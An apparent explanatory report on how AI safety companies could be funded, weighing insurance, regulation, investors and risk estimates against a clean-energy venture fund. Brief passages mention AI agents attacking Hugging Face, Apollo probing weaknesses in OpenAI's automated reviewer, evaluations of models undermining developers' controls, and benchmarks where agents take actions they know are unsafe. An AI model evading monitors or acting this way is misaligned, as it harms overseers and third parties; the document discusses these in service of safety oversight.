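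Insurance could give businesses a financial reason to buy safety tools. In a made-up example, an insurer covers companies that each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected cost is $10,000 per company a year, and the insurer charges $15,000. If an audit halves a company's risk, the insurer can lower the premium by $5,000 and still make the same profit, so a $3,000 audit pays for itself.

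However, AI agents may fail together, which is unusual for house fires. If 500 of the insurer's customers use the same AI model, one flaw could affect all of them at once and cost $500 million, more than 33 times the yearly premiums. The insurer therefore has to limit what it covers or pass some of the risk to larger insurers.

The limits also weaken insurance as a safeguard against catastrophe. Neely repeats AIUC's argument that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Coverager reports that coverage is capped at $50 million, so the insurer would have no direct financial reason to prevent the other $150 million of damage, or anything beyond it.

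Governments buy AI safety tools, but they also compete with the companies that sell them. The UK government's AI Security Institute develops Inspect, a widely used tool for running evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit research group, offers Docent, which helps people analyse what agents have done. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, praises both tools in *The case for AGI safety products* and thinks commercial companies could also have built them. But a startup selling a similar product has to persuade customers to pay for something they can get from a public body or a non-profit.

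### Demand created by accidents

A developer has strong reasons to buy tools that prevent accidents it would have to pay for. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's staff rushed to understand what caused this and other security breaches, and that its leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability startup. OpenAI now had an urgent practical use for interpretability, which may have seemed like long-term research a few years earlier.

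Apollo's monitoring work has also helped developers with immediate problems. In September 2026, Apollo tried to get past an automated reviewer that OpenAI uses with its coding agent, Codex. It found weaknesses, which the two companies are working to fix, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*. OpenAI would want to know about these weaknesses even if it cared only about its customers and reputation.

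Catastrophic risk is different because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a $2 million test would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a million. The expected benefit to the world is $10 million, so the test is worth buying. But the expected benefit to a developer worth $500 billion is at most $500,000, so it will decline the test if it considers only its shareholders. Some developers care about more than their shareholders, but a business that depends on their goodwill can lose its customers when money or time is short.

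An unfavourable result can also harm the developer that allowed the test. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how an outside report in November 2026 on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models led to calls for regulation. Such a result is useful to the public, but most companies wouldn't choose to buy it.

### Voluntary tests inside OpenAI

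The leading developers have nevertheless invited more outside scrutiny. In September 2026 they committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, and the non-profits METR and Transluce.

Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' controls, whether models have tried to do this inside the company, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for bad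 behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks well.

The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

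The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement fell short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The terms he quotes give Apollo some independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own independent evidence to publish something it learned from an employee.

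It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the four groups, or how much. Apollo's part is six people working for four months, or two person-years. Even at a generous $1 million per person-year, that would bring in only $2 million, with no guarantee of a second contract.

Non-profits can also do this work without needing it to become a large business. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote private reports for the participating developers, who then approved which confidential information it could publish. It designed the exercise so it could be repeated at regular intervals. A company selling similar assessments would have to offer something METR doesn't, such as more staff or faster results.

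### What new laws could change

Laws could create steady demand by requiring these tests, which are now voluntary. By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. None is law, but all three would set up evaluations of advanced AI, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

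Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give them a reason to pay for thorough tests early, much as drug companies pay for clinical trials. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on sales of safety tools would depend more on what the new regulator did.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. That could help AIUC, because companies with more to lose in court tend to buy more insurance. But the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might do some of the work that Apollo hopes to sell. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so a startup with two years of cash would take a large risk by relying on them.

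Hobbhahn compares AI safety products to solar power, which suggests how public support can help a product until ordinary customers want it. The comparison is less encouraging for investors, many of whom lost money on solar companies during the first clean technology boom. A law requiring evaluations could lead to similar losses if many companies offered the same tests and competed mainly on price.

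### General investors lead the large rounds

AI safety companies are raising money in a much better market than clean technology companies faced when BEV began, and general investors have led their largest rounds. Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50 million round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. B Capital led Goodfire's $150 million round in February 2026, which valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that investor Nat Friedman's firm led AIUC's first $15 million.

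These examples can't show how easily a typical safety startup raises money, because companies that fail to raise any seldom announce it. The companies here also have products that general investors can understand. Goodfire can sell to hospitals and software companies, and large businesses already buy security and insurance.

Several smaller investors specialise in AI safety. Juniper Ventures has backed Goodfire and Apollo. Lionheart Ventures invests in AI safety and mental health, and Halcyon combines a grant-making charity with a venture fund. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup programme Y Combinator, launched the Safe AI Fund (SAIF) in 2025. It offers young companies $100,000 each and has invested in Apollo. It is unclear how long these investors' funds last.

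SAIF's $100,000 is far less than the roughly $20 million per company that BEV's second fund had available. It can still help two founders who need six months to build a first version. If it buys 1% of a company and later rounds halve that stake, a $1 billion sale would return $5 million, or 50 times the investment. But SAIF can't support a struggling company for long, and it has little influence over the company once larger investors invest.

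Specialist investors might therefore have the most influence at the start, when they can help founders choose a product that reduces serious risks. Their money may also make the company's first outside round possible. 50Y, a venture firm that backs science-based companies, led Apollo's round. The round had more willing investors than it needed, so the specialists may have contributed more through advice or reputation than through money.

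AI developers have invested too. Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million round, and Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, put his own money into AIUC. Such investors know the technology and may become customers. Their stakes may also create conflicts of interest, since Goodfire now analyses models inside OpenAI and is partly owned by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules that include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

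A testing company that depends on a few large customers faces a related problem even without outside shareholders. If it criticises a developer too harshly, the developer can hire someone else. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work partly protects it, but OpenAI can still choose not to renew the agreement.

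### What grantmakers can fund

Grantmakers can pay for work that has no buyer. Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest in AI safety. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Breakthrough Energy's published list of BEV investors includes them both, so two of the field's most important donors already have experience investing in a twenty-year venture fund. The list doesn't show how much they invested or whether they would want a similar fund for AI safety.

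AI developers and philanthropists set up another source of grants, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023. It is separate from Ralston's fund and takes no shares in companies. It has more than $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and selected a recent group of projects from over 100 proposals. One grant went to SecureBio to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Another funded research at the University of Toronto on how AI systems punish one another when they work in groups. Few businesses would pay for either project, though both could be useful to everyone.

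Goodfire's latest round alone was about 15 times the $10 million, which shows how much more money is available once a company can promise profits. A venture investor can also sell a successful stake and use the proceeds to back other companies, while a grantmaker has to keep finding new donations. But a grant recipient can publish its methods for anyone to use, including competitors, which an investor would often object to.

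Apollo has used both kinds of money. It started in 2023 as a charitable project with eight researchers and engineers, and sought $1.4 million to complete its first-year budget. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said it made the change because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and a non-profit would struggle to meet it on a large scale.

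The change raised the question of who should benefit from research that donors had paid for. The new company bought the charity's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm, and the charity has to spend its remaining money on the original mission. Apollo still uses some philanthropic funding for its governance and research, while investors pay for the product team.

Apollo also reserved board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission ahead of profit. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, took the first one. The board had three seats in January 2026, and Apollo plans to reserve a second seat for a mission director when the board grows to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the votes at either size, so they could raise objections but couldn't win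 a vote without support from other directors.

### Purchases and changes of business so far

No company in the table is known to have given its early investors a full exit. Goodfire came closest when OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information. Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, according to a report Mowshowitz describes. At that price, investors in the February round would have made about four times their money in less than a year, whereas BEV waited seven and a half years for Fervo's listing.

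Goodfire's decision to turn down the purchase may have been good for safety as well as for its own ambitions. If OpenAI owned the company, other developers might lose access to its tools or hesitate to share their models with it. But Goodfire's shareholders are still waiting for cash, and the next offer could be lower. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role in OpenAI's programme looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish some of them.

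Investors in AI security have had more conventional exits. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Both startups sold products for testing and protecting AI systems. F5 announced in September 2025 that it would pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. These buyers already sell security to thousands of businesses and can add an AI product. They have less reason to buy a company that mainly sells independent opinions on catastrophic risk, and those opinions would lose some of their value if a large technology company owned the business.

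Apollo changed direction again in October 2026, when it said it would move away from attacking developers' monitoring systems from outside and focus mainly on evaluations from inside the companies. That work depends on a few developers continuing to give it access. Apollo also continues to develop Watcher, which it could sell to thousands of companies.

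## Choosing AI safety companies by the risk they could reduce

BEV can judge technologies by whether they could cut emissions by half a gigaton a year, because a tonne of CO2 does the same damage whether it comes from a cement kiln or a car. Scientists also know roughly how much the world emits and which industries emit it. A fund for AI safety tools would have to compare, say, a monitor for coding agents with a filter for dangerous biology questions, and there is no common unit for the risk each one reduces.

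### Why AI risk has no tonne

Saeri, Graham and colleagues tried to put AI's harms on one scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by asking 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk from negligible to catastrophic. A harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Taken literally, these thresholds equate one death with $100,000 of damage. Permanent authoritarian rule also counted as catastrophic, though they note that its harm might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than of one million.

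The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. A fund can't add these figures to get a world total, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Without a total, the fund has no equivalent of BEV's 1% of world emissions.

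A common unit is more realistic within one kind of harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, measure cyberattacks in expected dollars lost per year:

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

If 1,000 attackers each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, the yearly loss is $50 million. A security tool that lowers the success rate to 1.5% saves $12.5 million a year. Murray and colleagues built nine such models, but they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, human experts' estimates of how much AI would raise the risk sometimes differed more than tenfold from those of AI models simulating experts.

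### A worked estimate: a filter for dangerous biology

The nearest equivalent of BEV's estimate for a safety tool is a product of four numbers:

risk reduced = chance of the harm × share the tool could prevent × share of relevant systems using it × part that would not have happened anyway

Suppose a startup sells AI developers a filter that blocks help with making dangerous viruses. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

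The filter could prevent only part of this risk, since the forecasts include laboratory accidents. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* suggests a rough upper limit. Experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4%, if AI companies also had strong safeguards and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. The filter is one part of that package, so 30% is a generous high value. The remaining values in the table are guesses.

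| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an outbreak in a year | 0.005% | 1% | 200 |
| Share of the risk the filter could prevent | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| Share of relevant AI systems using it | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Part developers would not have prevented anyway | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| **Cut in the yearly chance of an outbreak** | **1 in 800 million** | **1 in 1,300** | **600,000** |

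For an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, the filter would save an average of 75 lives a year at the high end and one life every 8,000 years at the low end, a range of nearly six orders of magnitude.

This exaggerates the uncertainty, because the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, an equally reliable range for the product still spans a factor of about 1,200, from about 0.003 to 3 lives a year. For a clean cement, BEV has to guess only the market share, and a guess of 1% to 30% spans a factor of 30.

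Someone applying BEV's own test would assume that the filter succeeds and ignore what developers would have done anyway. That would remove the last two factors, but the high estimate from the first two alone would still be 6,000 times the low one.

### What a fund could measure instead

Coverage of the leading developers' models is easy to count. If three of five equally large developers use a monitor, and each runs it on 40% of its agents' work, the monitor covers 24% of the five developers' agent work. This replaces one guess in the table with a number the fund can check. But a monitor can cover every model without catching anything, and unless the fund defined coverage carefully, a single test before release would count as much as constant supervision.

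Counting incidents is a better way to find out whether a tool works, at least for common failures such as deleted databases, but it is useless for rare disasters. If an outbreak has a 0.3% chance each year, there is a 94% chance that none will happen during a fund's twenty years, with or without the filter.

A tool can also catch every incident by always raising the alarm. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which an AI model labels records of agents' work as safe or unsafe. The test's main score, F1, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe records caught. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" is right in 53% of its alarms and catches every unsafe record, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 AI models tested scored lower. A fund should therefore ask how many incidents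 a tool misses and, separately, how many false alarms it raises.

The fund also needs to know how often each kind of problem comes up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) combined one model's refusal rates with the frequency of harmful requests in real conversations. The model refused 98% of requests about self-harm and 85% of requests for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were over a hundred times as common. Multiplying the paper's figures gives about one unrefused self-harm request in every 90,000 requests and one unrefused request for sexual content in every 110, although the paper prints a lower rate for sexual content. These rates don't account for how much harm a response does.

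When lawmakers or standards bodies adopt a company's method, that is evidence that someone other than its investors finds the method useful. Adoption could also spread the method widely, but it usually comes too late to help a fund choose very young companies. A law can also make a weak test permanent. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and found that 81% covered only risks researchers had already defined, and just 36 distinguished between levels of severity. If a regulator required one of the weaker tests, its maker would have steady sales and little reason to look for new dangers.

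Outside researchers can try to defeat a product before the fund invests, as Apollo did with OpenAI's automated reviewer. They are better at finding flaws than at predicting how much a risk will change. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to making a virus. The median virologist expected 40% of those with AI models to complete the three main tasks, and 30% of those with only the internet. In the trial, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed them. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

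Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI progress. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A fund would learn more by paying researchers to attack a product than by asking them how much risk it will remove. The attacks would show whether the product works where it is used, and a count of coverage would show how widely that is.

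### What existing investors ask for

AI safety investors publish much looser criteria. Juniper Ventures backs companies "working to make AI safe, secure and beneficial for humanity", and Lionheart Ventures supports "the wise development of transformative technologies", according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Entrepreneurship v1.0*. Ralston's Safe AI Fund looks for startups that improve safety, security or responsible deployment, according to McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*.

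Halcyon has more specific interests, including defending against AI-driven cyberattacks, protecting trained models from theft and monitoring large computing clusters, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. But a list of topics doesn't exclude small ideas, because a minor product can address an important topic.

Seldon Labs, which runs a short support programme for AI safety startups, helps founders work out a "theory of change", an explanation of how their product would reduce risk. It says one way its programme could fail is that some companies drift away from safety-critical problems anyway. None of these investors' published criteria includes a minimum amount of risk reduction, though they may apply stricter tests in private.

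### Tools that make AI more capable

A safety tool can increase the risk it is meant to reduce if it leads a company to run more AI agents. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of doing serious damage, so it should expect ten incidents a year. If a monitor halves that chance and the company then feels safe enough to run 3,000 agents, it should expect 15 incidents a year.

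A reader who was considering building monitors raised a similar worry in the comments on Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products*. If monitors make AI reliable enough for more commercial uses, developing new models becomes more profitable. Hobbhahn replied that Apollo had considered this in depth, and that its monitors were unlikely to advance the most capable models because hundreds of people at the leading developers already work on that full-time. This is a reasonable answer about the pace of research, but it doesn't address the extra investment that higher profits would attract.

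The same reader suggested asking whether an AI company that cared only about profit would build the product itself. If so, the last factor in the worked estimate is also close to zero, since the tool would exist without the fund. Goodfire's work on invented facts is hard to classify by this test, because a model that invents fewer facts is both safer to rely on and easier to sell.

Hobbhahn agrees that the approach depends on this. He calls safety products "an actively bad idea" if what customers want differs too much from what reduces extreme risks. He thinks the two are close enough in the case of monitoring, but says this has not yet been confirmed in practice.

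### Tools that mainly reassure

A good safety score can persuade a developer to release a model, or a customer to trust it, even if the score measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how often this might happen. They combined the results of a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, and checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and minus 100% the reverse.

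| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A developer could improve its scores on them by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. That would be misleading because, as the last two rows show, more capable models flattered users more and contained more knowledge about weapons. Ren and colleagues blamed such claims partly on public relations and the wish to win grants. A fund that paid for high safety scores would add another incentive. Ren and colleagues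 also warned that a low correlation with general capability doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

Wang and colleagues later tested models released in 2024 and 2025 and found that the correlation between safety scores and capability depends on how a benchmark is scored. On R-Judge, the correlation with a general knowledge test was 71% when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 16% when it counted only the safe ones. Three agent-safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently, so a company could choose the one on which its product scored best.

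One of the three, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of them it completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B scored best, but it was one of the weakest of the 18 models on a test of science knowledge, and some of its apparent safety may have been incompetence. Tests of what an agent knows can also overstate its safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveys 40 benchmarks, and in several of them agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

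A fund can avoid part of this problem by testing the same model with and without a startup's tool, so that any difference comes from the tool rather than a more capable model. Ren and colleagues found that researchers often drop rules like this once a benchmark becomes popular, but an investor can make the test a condition of funding.

### Would a minimum threshold still help?

A threshold can work even with a very poor estimate if the fund applies it only to the estimate's high end. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) does something similar with the cost of reducing existential risk, here meaning human extinction, by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). It recommends enthusiastic funding for projects that can do this for about $5 million and none for those that need more than about $3 billion. The higher figure comes from a rough guess at the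 most humanity could spend on such a threat, and is meant to discard weak ideas early.

NunoSempere's estimate for ordinary technical safety research runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduced. Almost all of that range lies between the two limits, so a fund can use them to reject an absurd project but not to choose between two plausible ones.

An AI safety fund could ask whether a tool, on the most favourable assumptions, would cut the yearly chance of a named catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000. The biology filter passes easily, with a high estimate of 75 in 100,000. A startup selling the same kind of filter only for shops' customer service chatbots would fail this test. Even if its product could prevent 0.1% of the outbreak risk and reached 1% of the relevant systems, and half of its effect were additional, it would cut the yearly chance of an outbreak by only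 1 in 20 million, which is 200 times too small. The product might still be a good business, but a safety fund could leave it to ordinary investors.

Passing would prove very little, since the low estimate for the biology filter is 8,000 times below the threshold. The fund would still have to test the product and check whether it makes AI more dangerous in other ways. It would also have to repeat the assessment at each funding round, because startups often change their products. A strict rule could wrongly reject a company whose modest first product would pay for an important second one, so founders should be able to make that case with a specific plan.

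On those terms, a minimum is worth having because it takes little work and would make it harder for a fund to call an AI product a safety investment merely because it is useful.

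## Whether AI safety tools need a long-lived, billionaire-backed fund

BEV has a twenty-year horizon mainly because its companies have to develop new hardware and then build factories and power plants. Most AI safety companies write software, so this reason hardly applies to them. A better reason for a long-lived fund is that customers may not want a safety tool until a law or an accident changes their minds. But companies could survive that wait in other ways, and AI changes so fast that waiting is unusually risky.

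### How the two kinds of company differ

The table compares the two kinds of company using evidence from BEV's portfolio and AI safety startups. The last column is an inference, because nobody seems to have run a twenty-year fund for AI safety tools.

| | BEV's companies | AI safety companies | Would BEV's design help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital needed | Up to $400 million for development, then perhaps $1 billion for a first full-scale plant | $100,000 to start, about $200 million for one of the largest | Rarely |
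| Time to a working product | Often ten years | Probably one to three years | Rarely |
| Main technical risk | The product costs too much | The product stops working on newer AI models | No |
| Later investors | Scarce when a company needs its first plant | Plentiful for products with a broad market | Only for products without one |
| Likely buyers of the company | Industrial companies, or the public through a listing | Security companies and AI developers | Yes, for independent evaluators |

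The largest difference is in capital. BEV's second fund had about $20 million for each company. If an AI safety company needs $5 million from its first backer, which is generous for a small software team, a fund could support 50 of them for $250 million before fees. Raising that much doesn't take a group of billionaires. Goodfire needed far more than $5 million, and general investors supplied it.

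Small funds still depend on later investors. McKay reports that the Safe AI Fund makes its $100,000 investments through an agreement called a SAFE. A SAFE normally turns into shares only when the company next raises money at a fixed price. If no later investor appears, the fund may never own any shares.

AI safety tools also carry a different kind of technical risk from climate technology. The physics of fusion won't change, so extra years help a fusion company reach a fixed target. An interpretability company that learns to read this year's models may have to start again if developers change how they build them, so it may never finish, however long its funding lasts.

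A long life could matter most when a fund sells its shares in an independent evaluator. Suppose a fund paid $3 million for 15% of a company that tests AI models and earns $2 million a year in profit. A ten-year fund nearing its end has to sell, and the best offer may come from a developer whose models the company tests. A fund with ten more years could refuse that offer. If the company paid out all its profit, the fund would collect $300,000 a year, or 10% of what it invested. But a twenty-year fund also has to sell eventually, so an evergreen fund, which has no end date, would suit this company better.

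### Waiting for a law is cheap

A software company can spend much less than a battery maker while it waits for customers. Employing eight people at $300,000 each, including computing, costs $2.4 million a year, or $14.4 million over six years. The battery maker ESS lost seven times that six-year total in 2022 alone.

An ordinary fund may also have enough time. Suppose it invests in an evaluator in 2027 and Congress passes a law requiring outside tests in 2029. The requirement takes effect 18 months later, and the company needs another three and a half years to build sales and find a buyer. The fund sells its stake in 2034, three years before its deadline. It would run out of time only if Congress passed the law after about 2032.

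So waiting for regulation is a reason for a fund to last more than ten years only if the wait is very long. The evaluator's harder problem is keeping its product useful throughout the wait.

### Products that go out of date

Suppose a safety product has a 10% chance each year of becoming irrelevant, perhaps because AI developers build the same feature into their own models. Investors want to earn 15% a year on average across all such products. The ones that survive have to make up for the ones that become worthless, so a survivor that pays off after t years must return

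(1.15 ÷ 0.9)^t

times the stake. That is about 3.4 times for a payoff in year 5 and 40 times for one in year 15. Without the risk of irrelevance, the payoff in year 15 would have to be only 8.1 times the stake.

The 10% is illustrative, but investors' remarks suggest it is plausible. *Portfolio review takes on a new urgency for VCs* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes Eric Acher of the venture firm Monashees as saying that AI was "changing the half-life of a thesis". At 10% a year, half of all products would be irrelevant after six and a half years. Kamran Ansari of Kapital Ventures told Garfinkle that 10 to 20% of his portfolio companies felt very vulnerable, on top of the usual failures. If that damage built up over two years, the rate would be 5 to 11% a year. However, some vulnerable companies will recover, and Ansari was talking about startups in general.

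The risk could also grow. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate on the main benchmark was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

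METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the findings. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

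Nobody has measured whether safety products go out of date faster when AI improves faster. If they do, the multiples change as follows.

| How fast products go out of date | Yearly chance of irrelevance | Payoff in year 5 | Payoff in year 10 | Payoff in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| Starting assumption | 10% | 3.4 | 12 | 40 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 14% | 4.2 | 18 | 74 |
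| Twice as fast | 19% | 5.8 | 33 | 192 |

In the bottom row, a payoff in year 5 is still realistic for a good startup. A payoff in year 15 would require a 192-fold return from the typical surviving product, which would be extraordinary.

Some researchers doubt that the speed-up will last. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted that OpenAI's models made a similar jump in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason. Anthropic's later jump might be the same one-off effect, delayed. In that case, progress across the industry may not have sped up much since 2024, and the bottom row is too pessimistic.

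There is a similar dispute about OpenAI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measure progress by how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. According to them, OpenAI's models have improved about seven times faster on this measure since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, replies that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and may have been catching up, in which case the pace would fall again afterwards.

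The calculation is too harsh on companies that can replace their products. Apollo Research changed its main line of work within weeks in autumn 2026, and its staff and reputation kept their value. Ansari thinks startups have some protection if they hold regulated licences or proprietary data that others can't easily get. Among AI safety companies, these could include an insurer with years of claims data from failed AI agents, or an evaluator if a future law required evaluators to hold a licence. Among software companies, patient investment makes most sense for these.

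### What a patient backer could offer

A patient backer could let a company refuse revenue that comes with harmful conditions. Suppose an evaluator spends $5 million a year and earns $4 million, half of it from a developer that now demands the right to approve every published finding. If the evaluator refuses and loses the contract, its yearly loss grows from $1 million to $3 million. A backer that has set aside $12 million can cover this for four years. Without such a backer, the evaluator would have to find new investors within months, so it would probably accept the developer's demand.

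A company's legal structure can't fully replace this support. ECGI's *Aligned structuring of AI startups* discusses giving formal control to people chosen to protect a company's mission, but warns that investors may keep a lot of informal influence. An investor with no votes can still decline to join the next funding round. But the evaluator in the example needs only four years of support, from a backer that agrees with its reasons. A twenty-year fund whose investors mainly wanted profit might press it to sign.

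A long-lived fund would also help in a slump. If AI share prices collapsed, general investors might leave AI safety as quickly as they left clean technology after its first boom, but the fund's limited partners would still have to pay in the money they had contractually committed.

An AI safety fund would be less secure than BEV was. BEV's first investors made their fortunes in software, online shopping, hedge funds and oil refining, so a bad year for batteries didn't affect their ability to pay. The likely donors to an AI safety fund hold much of their wealth in AI companies, which are also the main customers for some safety tools. A collapse in the AI industry could hurt the fund's donors, its companies' customers and the other investors all at once. The fund would be much safer if it collected cash at the start instead of relying on pledges.

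The third argument is that patient investors can pay for ideas before a market exists. The essay *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups* notes that OpenAI never gave its safety team the resources it had promised. It proposes that investors fund neglected ideas for keeping AI under control and earn outsized rewards if those ideas prove useful. This could work for a method that makes models more reliable, because developers would pay for it, but it isn't clear who would reward investors for a method that only makes a catastrophe less likely.

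### Arguments against waiting

The main argument against a long fund is that the most important years may be few and close. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through what METR's finding implies. Progress comes from both better research methods and more computing power, so doubling the overall rate of progress would require methods to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model their own work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to roughly 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

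Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next one, though she calls this estimate very uncertain. She works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. The speed-up wouldn't compound if nostalgebraist is right that it is a one-off jump.

BEV's early pace would be far too slow for a world like that. At the same pace, a $1 billion AI safety fund that opened in January 2027 would have committed only about $100 million by the end of 2028. The money held back for follow-up rounds in the 2030s might come too late to matter.

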